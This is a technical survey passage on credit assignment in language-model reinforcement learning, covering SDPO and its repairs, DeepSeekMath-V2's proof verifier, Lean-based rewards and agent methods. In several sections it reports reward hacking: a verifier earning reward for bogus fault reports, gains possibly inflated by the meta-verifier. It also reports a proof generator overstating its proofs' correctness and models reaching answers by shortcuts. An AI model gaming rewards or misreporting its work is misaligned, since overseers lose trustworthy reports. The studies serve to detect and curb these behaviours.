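Hübotter and colleagues show that this is a form of reinforcement learning in which the following quantity replaces GRPO's weight:

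log ratio of token *v* = log [π(*v* | *x*, *f*, *y* before *t*) / π(*v* | *x*, *y* before *t*)]

SDPO's "advantage" measures how the feedback changes a token's probability, not how the token changes the chance of success. It also covers tokens that the student could have written but didn't. In practice, SDPO computes it for the student's 100 most probable tokens at each position and groups the rest together. The self-teacher doesn't generate any text, so the extra computation is one pass over each attempt.

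### One update on the fraction problem

Suppose another attempt in the group reached 14 and contained the line 5x = 6x − 14. SDPO puts that attempt into the prompt as a correct solution, asks for a solution to the original problem, and recomputes the token probabilities of the faulty attempt. The table shows invented probabilities for the token that follows "5x = 6x −" in line 4.

| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Log ratio | Push |
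|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 | −0.78 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.90 | +1.28 | +0.70 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.08 |

A language model gives each token a raw score before converting the scores to probabilities, and the last column shows the direction in which one update moves those scores:

push = student's probability × (log ratio − average log ratio)

The average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −1.53. GRPO would give the "7" the same negative weight as every other token in the attempt and would not act on "14", because the attempt doesn't contain it. SDPO directly lowers the probability of "7" and raises the probability of "14".

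In lines 1 to 3, the log ratios should be close to zero if the correct attempt starts the same way. If it starts by naming the denominator instead, the self-teacher may assign a low probability to "call the numerator x", although the line is fine. Line 5 is a harder case because "x = 7" follows from line 4, but the solution in the prompt ends in 14. If that makes "14" more probable after "x =", SDPO trains the policy to conclude from 5x = 6x − 7 that x is 14.

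The feedback doesn't always need to include a correct solution. In one published example, Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The log ratios were near zero for most of the code and negative where the code set the end of the range.

### Experiments against GRPO

The first experiments gave SDPO no more information than GRPO. The tasks were undergraduate questions in four sciences from the SciKnowEval benchmark, and a set of tool-use problems. A checker reported only whether each answer was right, so SDPO used a successful attempt from the same group as feedback on the failed ones. After five hours of training, two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct, averaged 70.2 per cent with SDPO and 66.6 per cent with GRPO.

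About 70 per cent of that gain comes from one of the ten comparisons, in which Olmo scored 80.0 per cent on chemistry with SDPO and 56.7 per cent with GRPO. In the other nine, SDPO led by about one point on average, and GRPO did better in three of them. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long on average. On one chemistry question, the GRPO policy wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO policy answered correctly in 764 tokens.

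The coding experiments used richer feedback, with error messages and failing tests returned for failed attempts. On the 131 contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, while GRPO reached 41.2. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues point out that Claude Sonnet 4 scores only 40.5 on the public leaderboard, but the comparison is unfair because Qwen3-8B was trained on the same problems it was scored on. Half of the tests supplied feedback during training, and the full set determined the final score.

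To find the source of the improvement, the team averaged the log ratios over each attempt, so that all its tokens got the same weight, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so part of the gain comes from the feedback, not from assigning credit to particular tokens. Using separate log ratios for the 100 most probable tokens at each position improved the results further.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of feedback. After 60 rounds, it was 39.9 per cent with only the test output, 42.6 with only successful attempts, and 48.3 with both. Adding the failed attempt lowered accuracy to 44.5, because the self-teacher then tended to favour what the student had already written.

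SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size. It was large for Qwen3-8B and small for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters. SDPO did worse than GRPO on an older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing the two signals helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the larger ones. None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

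### What SDPO removes and what it still needs

SDPO needs no annotators or separate PRM, and it doesn't need to divide an attempt into steps. It computes the signal anew for each attempt, so it has no fixed step labels.

SDPO does need useful feedback. If a maths problem has only an answer check and every attempt fails, the prompt can include only the fact that the answer was wrong, and SDPO has little advantage over GRPO. Error messages can help when every attempt fails. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine coding problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts, training the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling and 35.6 per cent for keeping the feedback in a long conversation.

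At the start, the self-teacher could almost never solve these problems, even with the feedback in its prompt. It could still improve the policy gradually. The sample is small, though, and includes only problems that at least one of the three methods solved.

SDPO also needs a model that can use the feedback, which probably explains the poor results with small models. The self-teacher must not change too quickly. When it always used the policy's latest weights, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy was 36.1 per cent. A self-teacher with the original weights reached 48.8 per cent, and one whose weights could change but had to stay close to the original ones reached 50.6 per cent. Hübotter and colleagues leave agents that act over many turns to future work.

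### Disagreement that appears later

SDPO changes each token's probability according to the disagreement between the student and the self-teacher at that token. It ignores whether the token leads to a position where the two disagree later. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) gives a two-step example in which this matters.

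At each step, the policy chooses a, b or c, and it earns a reward of 1 if its first choice is b. It can learn how often to choose a, but it must divide the remaining probability equally between b and c. At first, the policy and the teacher both choose evenly among the three. If the first choice is b or c, they also agree about the second. After a, the teacher's probabilities for the second choice are about 0.25 for a, 0.73 for b and 0.02 for c, which the policy can't match because its probabilities for b and c must be equal.

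There is no disagreement at the first step, so SDPO's local gradient changes nothing there. The policy keeps choosing b one time in three, for an average reward of 1/3. The full gradient also includes the disagreement that follows a. A KL of log 2 remains on that branch even after the policy has adapted as well as it can, so the policy learns to choose a less often. The total loss is lowest when the policy chooses a one time in five and b two times in five, for an average reward of 2/5.

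The example proves that the local gradient can miss the consequences of an early choice, but it is weaker evidence that the full gradient leads to higher rewards. The policy learned to avoid the branch where it couldn't imitate the teacher, and the reward happened to be outside that branch. It didn't learn from the teacher that b was better, because the teacher also chooses b only one time in three. If the reward had been for choosing a, the full gradient would have lowered it from 1/3 to 1/5.

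A second example shows that reducing the KL divergence can lower the student's average reward even when the teacher is better. Suppose three answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them with probabilities of 5, 45 and 50 per cent, and the teacher with 30, 5 and 65 per cent. The teacher's average reward is 0.325, and the student's is 0.275. But a small step that reduces SDPO's loss takes probability from the middle answer and gives four times as much of it to the worst answer as to the best, so the student's average reward falls. Something similar happened in the fraction table, where the "all others" row received a small positive push although the self-teacher didn't favour those tokens.

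The proposed repair, DistIL, extends DAgger, an older method in which a learner acts and an expert shows what it would have done in the same situations. DistIL replaces the KL divergence with

cross-entropy = − sum of π(*v* | *x*, *f*, *y* before *t*) × log π(*v* | *x*, *y* before *t*) over all tokens *v*

For a small, idealised step, this moves the student's probabilities straight towards the teacher's. In the three-answer example, they change in proportion to +25, −40 and +15, and the average reward rises. DistIL also gives each token a share of the disagreement that follows it, so in the fraction attempt some of the blame for line 4 would fall on the three correct lines before it, as in PRIME.

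On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2 per cent and SDPO 46.7. Agrawal and colleagues also trained on 738 very hard maths problems, using reference solutions as the feedback. GRPO produced no learning because every attempt failed. DistIL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 50.3 to 55.3 per cent, while accuracy after SDPO was 49.6 per cent. This kind of training requires someone to supply the reference solutions.

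These results reflect both the new loss and the new way of assigning credit. The team separated their effects only in materials science, where removing the credit for later disagreement lowered accuracy and made it less stable. DistIL's overall lead over SDPO in that subject was only 0.3 points with the same Qwen3-8B model, so this is weak support for the two-step argument.

### Credit that has little to do with the problem

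Another objection concerns what the log ratio measures. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, use Bayes' rule to rewrite it as

log ratio of token *t* = log P(*f* | *x*, *y* up to *t*) − log P(*f* | *x*, *y* before *t*)

So a token gets credit for making the feedback more probable. In the fraction example, writing "7" makes the feedback 14 times less probable. The log ratios of a whole attempt add up to log [P(*f* | *x*, *y*) / P(*f* | *x*)], because the intermediate terms cancel as they did for advantages.

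The formula assumes that the model's probabilities with and without the feedback come from one consistent joint distribution, which training doesn't guarantee. It also fits some kinds of feedback better than others. For example, a faulty line makes its own error message more probable, so the formula, taken literally, would give the line credit for causing the error. SDPO's prompt avoids this by presenting the message as feedback on an earlier failed attempt and asking for a correct solution.

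A token can make the feedback more probable without having much to do with the problem. In one coding attempt, "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" got about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues therefore replace the problem with an unrelated one, *x*′, keep the attempt and the feedback the same, and compute the self-teacher's probabilities again. Their method, CREDIT, subtracts part of the result:

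corrected signal = log ratio − λ log π(*v* | *x*′, *f*, *y* before *t*)

A token that is still probable under the wrong problem loses some of its credit relative to other tokens. In the coding example, removing this generic credit left positive credit for problem-related words such as "swap" and "contiguous", and negative credit for "median", which belonged to a wrong approach.

With λ at 0.1, CREDIT scored 49.8 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 48.1 for SDPO, and took only 1 per cent longer per round. Larger values of λ gave worse results because they removed useful credit as well. This could also happen at step 4 of the fraction attempt. Whether the line should end in 7 or 14 depends on line 3, which remains in the self-teacher's input after the problem has changed, so the test could classify the most important token in the attempt as generic.

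Shen and colleagues also found that the self-teacher needs information from outside the model. In one run, they let the policy reason at length before answering and gave the self-teacher that reasoning but no correct solution. Accuracy rose to 57.1 per cent by round 35, then fell to 26.7 per cent.

### A corrected mistake or a leaked answer

SDPO treats strong disagreement between the student and the self-teacher as a sign that the student made a mistake. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a sign that the self-teacher is relying too much on information the student won't have later, which it calls *privileged information leakage*. Line 5 of the fraction attempt is an example, since a policy that learns to write "x = 14" after incorrect algebra has learned a shortcut to one answer.

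DemoPSD trains the student towards a blend of the two distributions:

target ∝ (self-teacher's probability)^(1−α) × (student's probability)^α

The stronger the disagreement *d* at a token, the more weight the student's own probability gets:

α = 2 × 0.15 × (1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)) − 1/2)

Here *d* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, and β sets how sharply α changes with *d*. For the token in line 4, *d* is about 0.27. If β is 50, α reaches its maximum of 0.15, and every push in the earlier table shrinks by 15 per cent. The push on the "7" is then −0.66 instead of −0.78.

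In this case, DemoPSD weakens a correction that was right. The amount of disagreement can't distinguish line 4, where the self-teacher found a real error, from line 5, where it may have copied the answer. The cap on α limits the damage but also leaves at least 85 per cent of any leaked signal in place. By the end of training, the average α was between 0.03 and 0.06.

Even so, Li and colleagues report a large effect on unfamiliar questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SciKnowEval and tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At the end of training, DemoPSD averaged 54.4 per cent and SDPO 46.5 per cent. SDPO's accuracy on the chemistry questions had fallen from 40.5 to 28.6 per cent. DemoPSD's policy also kept its probabilities spread more widely over possible next tokens, so its attempts varied more.

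The decline on GPQA could come from leakage or from ordinary overfitting. The comparison also leaves out GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues had found no such problem after training on code. Their SDPO policy averaged 42.4 on four tests of other abilities, compared with 41.8 for GRPO and 43.5 before training. A correct solution in the prompt may leak more than an error message does. A more direct test would count how often the trained policy reaches a right answer through wrong steps, as Uesato and colleagues did for school mathematics.

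### Comparing the repairs

The table gives average accuracy on the SciKnowEval subjects. CREDIT's averages also include tool use.

| Repair | Model | GRPO | SDPO | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistIL | Qwen3-8B | 71.1 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| DistIL | Olmo3-7B | 62.7 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| CREDIT | Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| CREDIT | Olmo3-7B | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.2 |
| DemoPSD | Qwen3-4B | 60.5 | 63.4 | 65.1 |

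Each repair improves on SDPO in its own study, but none of the three studies compares its repair with the other two. The averages also include very noisy scores. More than half of CREDIT's gain with Olmo comes from biology, where the score rose from 42.0 to 54.1, and both scores have margins of error above 11 points. Li and colleagues tuned β separately for each subject, and in biology one of the two values they tried gave the same score as SDPO.

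SDPO's own results differ between studies by more than any of these average gains. With Qwen3-8B on chemistry, Hübotter and colleagues report 80.9 per cent, Agrawal and colleagues 80.2 and Shen and colleagues 65.6. Differences in hardware and training time may explain much of this gap, so only a comparison under the same conditions could show which repair works best.

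## DeepSeekMath-V2: verifying proofs that have no answer to check

Most of the methods above need a final answer or a set of tests, and a proof problem has neither. The problem already states the conclusion, so a flawed proof can still end with the right line. Formal proof checkers such as Lean are exact, but they accept only proofs written in a programming language. DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, using grades from a second model that reads the whole proof and lists its faults.

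### Right answers from shortcuts

Even when a problem has an answer to check, checking it may tell us little about the method. A policy could solve the fraction problem by trying 2, 4, 6 and so on until 14 gives 14/35. The attempt would use no algebra, yet every line would be correct and it would earn the full outcome reward.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this *solution hacking*. A solution counts as hacked if, at an essential step, it relies on search, guessing or recall instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. In one example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81 per cent thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it fits, but never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87 per cent) or the nitrate (77 per cent).

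Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry without knowing an automatic auditor's verdicts on them. Ren and colleagues used 180 of these labels to tune a panel of three models, which decides by majority and never lets a model judge its own solutions. They then ran the panel on 3,528 solutions from eleven models. It flagged 28.3 per cent of solutions to olympiad-level problems and 37.4 per cent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. On a separate set of easy problems, it flagged 2.2 per cent. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions with right answers, the share flagged ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1.

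The panel missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts that experts had found and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because there were more misses than false alarms. But with these error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts if fewer than about 30 per cent of solutions contained them.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One model found six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product by testing numbers near the product's sixth root. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory the problem was testing, but finding the six primes proves the answer, since a number has only one prime factorisation.

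Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and to give up if they couldn't find a proper derivation. With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, but the share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. More than half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from losing correct answers that had used shortcuts.

Checking each step for errors doesn't solve the problem, because a well-executed numerical search has no wrong step. A step checker found errors in 85 per cent of sampled right answers that used shortcuts, but also in 53 per cent of those that didn't.

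Ren and colleagues suspect that training on final answers encourages shortcuts, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation. They did not test this, and newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts than older ones.

### Training a verifier on graded proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a verifier that needs no reference solution, because open problems have none. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise attempts. Mathematicians graded a sample of these attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

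The verifier writes a summary of the faults it finds and then gives a grade. If the output has the right format, its reward is

score reward = 1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

This reward has the same loophole as the one in TIPS, because it does not depend on whether the faults the verifier reports are real. A verifier that gives the faulty fraction attempt the right grade can earn the full reward even if it flags only line 2, which is correct.

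In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reject a proof for the wrong reason. They tested models on 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, and chose most of the proofs because an automatic verifier had been unsure about them. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1 per cent for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis. The best model scored 65.1 on a version of the ProcessBench F1 that also requires correct reasons.

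### Checking the criticisms

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added *meta-verification*, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. Experts graded some of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades. The verifier's reward became

verifier reward = score reward × meta-verification grade

If the meta-verifier gives the complaint about line 2 a grade of 0, the verifier now gets no reward for it, even though its overall verdict is right.

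On proofs kept out of training, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades for the proofs stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, and its scores had also been part of the verifier's reward. The improvement may therefore be partly reward hacking, and only new expert grades could rule this out.

Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. Someone told that line 4 fails to double the 7 can confirm it with one multiplication. But checking reported faults does not reveal those that the analysis overlooked.

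### Rewarding the proof generator

The model that writes the proofs, the *generator*, starts from the verifier's weights. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore reward both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × self-assessment reward

The self-assessment reward is calculated like the verifier's reward. It measures how closely the generator's own grade matches the verifier's grade, then multiplies the result by the meta-verification grade. A worthless proof presented as perfect earns 0, while the same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator can therefore earn more by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

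### Automatic labels for harder proofs

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so a fixed verifier would go out of date like the frozen PRMs in the PRIME experiments. Shao and colleagues therefore kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. At first, people labelled the proofs using the verifier's analyses, but labelling took longer as the problems got harder.

The automatic procedure uses more computation instead. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times. A fault is confirmed if most of its checks agree. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the lowest grade, that grade becomes its label. If no fault is confirmed in any analysis, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

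Repeated analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier detects only occasionally. If one analysis finds a flaw 10 per cent of the time, 32 independent analyses would all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw at all, every analysis will miss it, the proof will get a label of 1, and the next verifier will learn to accept the flaw. Automatic labelling can therefore have a ceiling, just as human labelling can.

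In the last two training iterations, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures.

### Results and the computation behind them

Experts graded the final model's proofs for three competitions. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

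These results took a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs in response to the criticisms from those checks, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The proofs of all the fully solved problems passed every check.

The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in single attempts at 91 easier problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the attempts. Shao and colleagues report no run with a frozen verifier or without meta-verification, so it is unclear how much updating the verifier or using meta-verification contributed.

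Kong and colleagues provide some separate support for the approach. They trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs, using a reward that depended on both its verdict and its reasons. The verifier accepts a proof only if all eight separate passes accept it. It scored 82.1 on held-out proofs when judged only on its verdicts, well above GPT-5.5.

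### One grade for the whole proof

The verifier grades the whole proof, so credit assignment under GRPO works as it does with an outcome reward.

Rewarding the self-assessment can also reinforce wrong proof steps. Suppose all eight proofs of a problem are graded 0, but four of the responses describe their flaws accurately while the other four claim success. The first four get a reward of 0.24 and the others get 0, so GRPO gives them weights of +1 and −1, respectively. Every line of the first four proofs, including the wrong lines, becomes more probable because the assessment at the end was accurate. Averaging over many attempts should cancel some of this effect.

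The verifier's analysis often locates the mistake, but training reduces the analysis to a number. The generator uses the location only when it revises a proof with the analysis in its prompt. A method like SDPO could turn the analysis into a training signal for each token, though Shao and colleagues did not try this.

Locating only the first error, as PRM800K does, may not be enough for proofs. Kong and colleagues found that model-written proofs often contain a minor slip, such as a mistake in notation, before the error that invalidates the argument. Their annotators therefore read the whole proof and marked *recoverable* errors separately from the first *fatal* one.

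### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A Lean proof is usually a series of commands called *tactics*, each of which either proves the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. If Lean accepts the whole proof, the statement follows from its definitions and assumptions. A confident tone can't make Lean accept a proof with a gap, though it might make a language model accept one.

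But Lean checks the formal statement, not the question that someone meant to ask. Suppose we translate the fraction problem as x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and declare all the numbers to be natural numbers. Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so 2/5 becomes 0. Then x = 10 satisfies the equation, because 10/23 becomes 0 too. Lean would accept a proof that 10 is a solution, although the answer to the original problem is 14.

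Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original. *EconCSLib* (2026) formalised 20 economics and computation papers in full and four in part. It describes this human check as the labour-intensive part of the work, and had not finished it for some of the papers.

A valid step can also be useless. If x is 14 and the goal is to prove that x ≥ 10, a tactic may replace the goal with x ≥ 20, since that would imply the original. The inference is valid, but the new goal is false, so the proof can't be completed from there. Lean checks whether a tactic is correct, but not whether it helps complete the proof.

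### The cost of formal proofs

Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean is becoming much cheaper. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used thousands of Claude agents to formalise a graduate textbook of about 500 pages in one week. The project cost around $100,000, which is about $200 per page, or $300 for each of the 340 main theorems and definitions. They estimate that a team of human experts would cost at least as much.

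Research-level results can take far more computation. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that formalising one such theorem and related material took about 30 billion tokens, or 238,000 per line of finished Lean code. Nearly all were input tokens, because the models had to reread files and error messages at every turn.

Reinforcement learning can avoid most of this work if the policy writes its proofs in Lean. People or models then translate only the problem statements, and Lean checks every attempt automatically. Shao and colleagues mention that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems.

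### Training on Lean's verdicts

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean's verdicts on individual tactics as training rewards. Every tactic in a successful proof gets 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later tactics get −0.1. The method subtracts the group's average success rate from these rewards and adds the result to the GRPO weight, but only at the first token of each tactic.

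If every proof in a group fails, GRPO alone provides no training signal, but this method still penalises the faulty tactics twice as strongly as the valid ones before them. Valid tactics in failed proofs also get a negative reward, so the policy can't increase its reward by padding failed proofs with them.

The table shows the percentage of problems on which at least one of 64 proofs succeeded. MiniF2F contains competition problems and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics. Both models have 7 billion parameters.

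| Training reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
| Whole proof only (GRPO) | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Both | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

Adding tactic rewards to GRPO improved results by at most 1.3 points and made no difference in one case. Exact step labels helped only a little here, though training used just 10,000 problems. With STP-Lean on MiniF2F, giving the tactic reward to every token instead of only the first lowered the score from 59.2 to 57.8. Kim and Yun explain that the first token usually names the tactic and so determines what happens next.

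### FoVer: from formal labels to ordinary text

Formal checkers can also label training data for PRMs that judge reasoning written in ordinary language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FoVer, which uses Z3 to check steps in logic problems and Isabelle to check steps in formal proofs about grade-school word problems.

For example, suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A". The first step validly derives B from "A implies B" and "A". If the second step then derives C from B and "A implies B", it is invalid because it cites the wrong premise. Z3 detects this without a person or language model judging the step, by testing whether the cited premises could be true while the conclusion is false.

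Kamoi and colleagues trained PRMs on 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, and tested them on ProcessBench. They measured how often a PRM scores a correct step above a wrong one, which would be 50 per cent by chance. Training raised this from 67.4 to 77.3 per cent for a Llama model and from 75.9 to 85.8 for a Qwen model. These figures aren't comparable with the F1 scores in earlier sections.

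The PRMs improved less at choosing answers. When they selected one of seven solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 54.7 per cent with Llama and from 64.8 to 66.2 with Qwen. On three unfamiliar reasoning tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects, the Llama PRM improved from 74.0 to 80.0 and outperformed two PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the Qwen PRM improved by only one point.

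Labels on formal steps surprisingly help with ordinary text, and *VeriBound* (2026) points out that earlier work offers no theory of why. The strictness of formal checking may also carry over to ordinary text. After FoVer training, the Llama PRM's score for a harmless step in one solution fell from 1.00 to 0.68, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44. Kamoi and colleagues did not use their PRMs in reinforcement learning, where such penalties could teach a policy to avoid useful approximations.

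## Agents that act over many turns

Most tasks have nothing like Lean to check each step, especially the tasks given to agents. An *agent* is a language model that acts on something outside itself, for example by searching the web, editing a file or running a command. In each *turn*, the agent reasons, takes an action and receives a response from its environment. Here a step is an action, and its merit depends on that response and on what the agent does next.

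Much of the recent work on credit assignment is about agents. Of the 56 methods Zhang had counted by the end of July 2026, 31 are for agents or a mixture of agents and reasoning, 21 are for reasoning alone, and 4 are for several agents working together.

### Why actions are hard to label

Suppose an agent has to change a server's port. Two configuration files set a port, the agent doesn't know which one the server reads, and the task allows only one file to differ from its original version at the end. A guess would succeed half the time. Instead, the agent writes a nonsense line into the first file and restarts the server. The server starts normally, so it must be reading the second file. The agent deletes the nonsense line and changes the port in the second file.

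An annotator following PRM800K's rules would probably label the nonsense line negative and stop labeling there. But if the edit raised the policy's chance of finishing the job from 4/8 to 7/8, it had an advantage of +3/8. No fixed label for this action is always right, because the same edit would be a mistake if the agent already knew which file the server read, or if customers were using the server.

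Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give two examples from web browsing. Clicking the wrong button may do no harm, because the agent can press the back button. Opening a login page takes the agent away from the page where it has to post a comment, but it can't post without logging in.

Measuring an action's advantage is also harder than in mathematics. VinePPO feeds the partial text back into the model, but doing that here would not undo the edit to the server's files. The developer also has to restore the files and running programs, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Zhang examined 42 of the methods in detail and found that 19 try to deal with limited replay and 32 with the lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps. The 42 are not a random sample, so these counts are only a rough guide to the field.

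Logs of past attempts cannot always replace replay. Zhang proves that they may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent resends an order in half its attempts, exactly those in which the shop's server has crashed. The log doesn't record the crashes, and every attempt succeeds. Resending may have rescued those orders, and it may have been harmless in the other half. Or those orders may have gone through anyway, and resending in the other half would have caused a failure by buying everything twice. The log is the same in both cases, but the average effect of resending on success is +1/2 in the first and −1/2 in the second.

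### TRCA: rules written before training

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each action by what it visibly changes, which avoids both replay and a judge model. The method is meant to provide a signal early in training, when successes are rare. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed in 96.5 per cent of its attempts at household and shopping tasks, and 85.6 per cent of the groups of attempts contained no success, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups. Human annotators and GPT-4o found a useful signal in 72.2 per cent of the actions in failed attempts, but that figure is generous because an action counted as useful if the environment merely accepted it.

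Before training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark from a description of the benchmark's commands and feedback. Five *evidence* rules detect new task-relevant information, five *execution* rules detect completed parts of the task, and five *invalidity* rules detect malformed, rejected or pointlessly repeated actions. A program fills in the details of each task, such as which object to find, and checks the rules after every action, so no language model does any scoring during training.

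Each action gets two scores. The *foundational* reward adds up all the rules the action satisfies, counting invalidity rules as negative. The *breakthrough* reward counts only evidence and execution rules that no earlier action in the attempt satisfied.

reward for an action = 0.2 × foundational reward + 0.8 × breakthrough reward

Suppose each category has a budget of 1, divided equally among its five rules. An action that satisfies one evidence rule for the first time earns 0.2. Satisfying the same rule again earns 0.04, and a rejected command subtracts 0.04.

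TRCA then adds the later rewards in the attempt, including the final outcome, discounted by 5 per cent per turn. It compares this total with the totals for other actions in similar situations, such as on the same product page with the same options selected. It normalises the difference as GRPO does and adds the ordinary GRPO weight for the whole attempt. Actions can therefore get different weights even if every attempt fails. The update changes only the probabilities of the tokens in the command, not those in the reasoning before it.

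In the server example, the agent learns nothing from the nonsense line until it restarts the server. If an evidence rule detects this new information and rewards the restart, the edit before it gets 95 per cent of that reward.

### What the rules reward by mistake

In one published example from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the agent has to put two pencils in a drawer. It takes a pencil from a desk, puts it in the drawer, returns to the desk and finds no more pencils. A rule gives it evidence credit for ruling out the desk. But the agent had already seen everything on the desk during its first visit, so it learned nothing new from the second.

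The rules can also reward failed attempts. In question answering, a well-formed but wrong answer earns execution credit if the agent has retrieved relevant evidence. The breakthrough reward is the change in a potential, like the extra rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell described, which do not change the best policy. But this potential does not return to zero at the end, so attempts that satisfy more rules earn more in total. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

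### Results on household and shopping tasks

The table compares success rates on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, averaged over three runs. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state by the outcomes of the attempts they were part of, and GraphGPO joins the attempts into a graph and scores an action by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal. HCAPO has the policy reassess its actions after the outcome is known.

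| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO | 91.7 | 93.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |

TRCA's lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is smaller than the standard deviation of TRCA's own runs (2.7 points for the small model and 1.4 for the larger one). Its lead of about 3 points on WebShop is more convincing. GiGPO is the closest method to a version of TRCA without the rules, and the rules seem to help a lot on WebShop. But GiGPO and HCAPO both do worse than GRPO on WebShop, so assigning credit more finely does not always improve results.

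On seven question-answering benchmarks, TRCA averaged 45.4 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter model and 48.4 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter one. HCAPO was the next best with both models, at 43.5 and 47.3 per cent.

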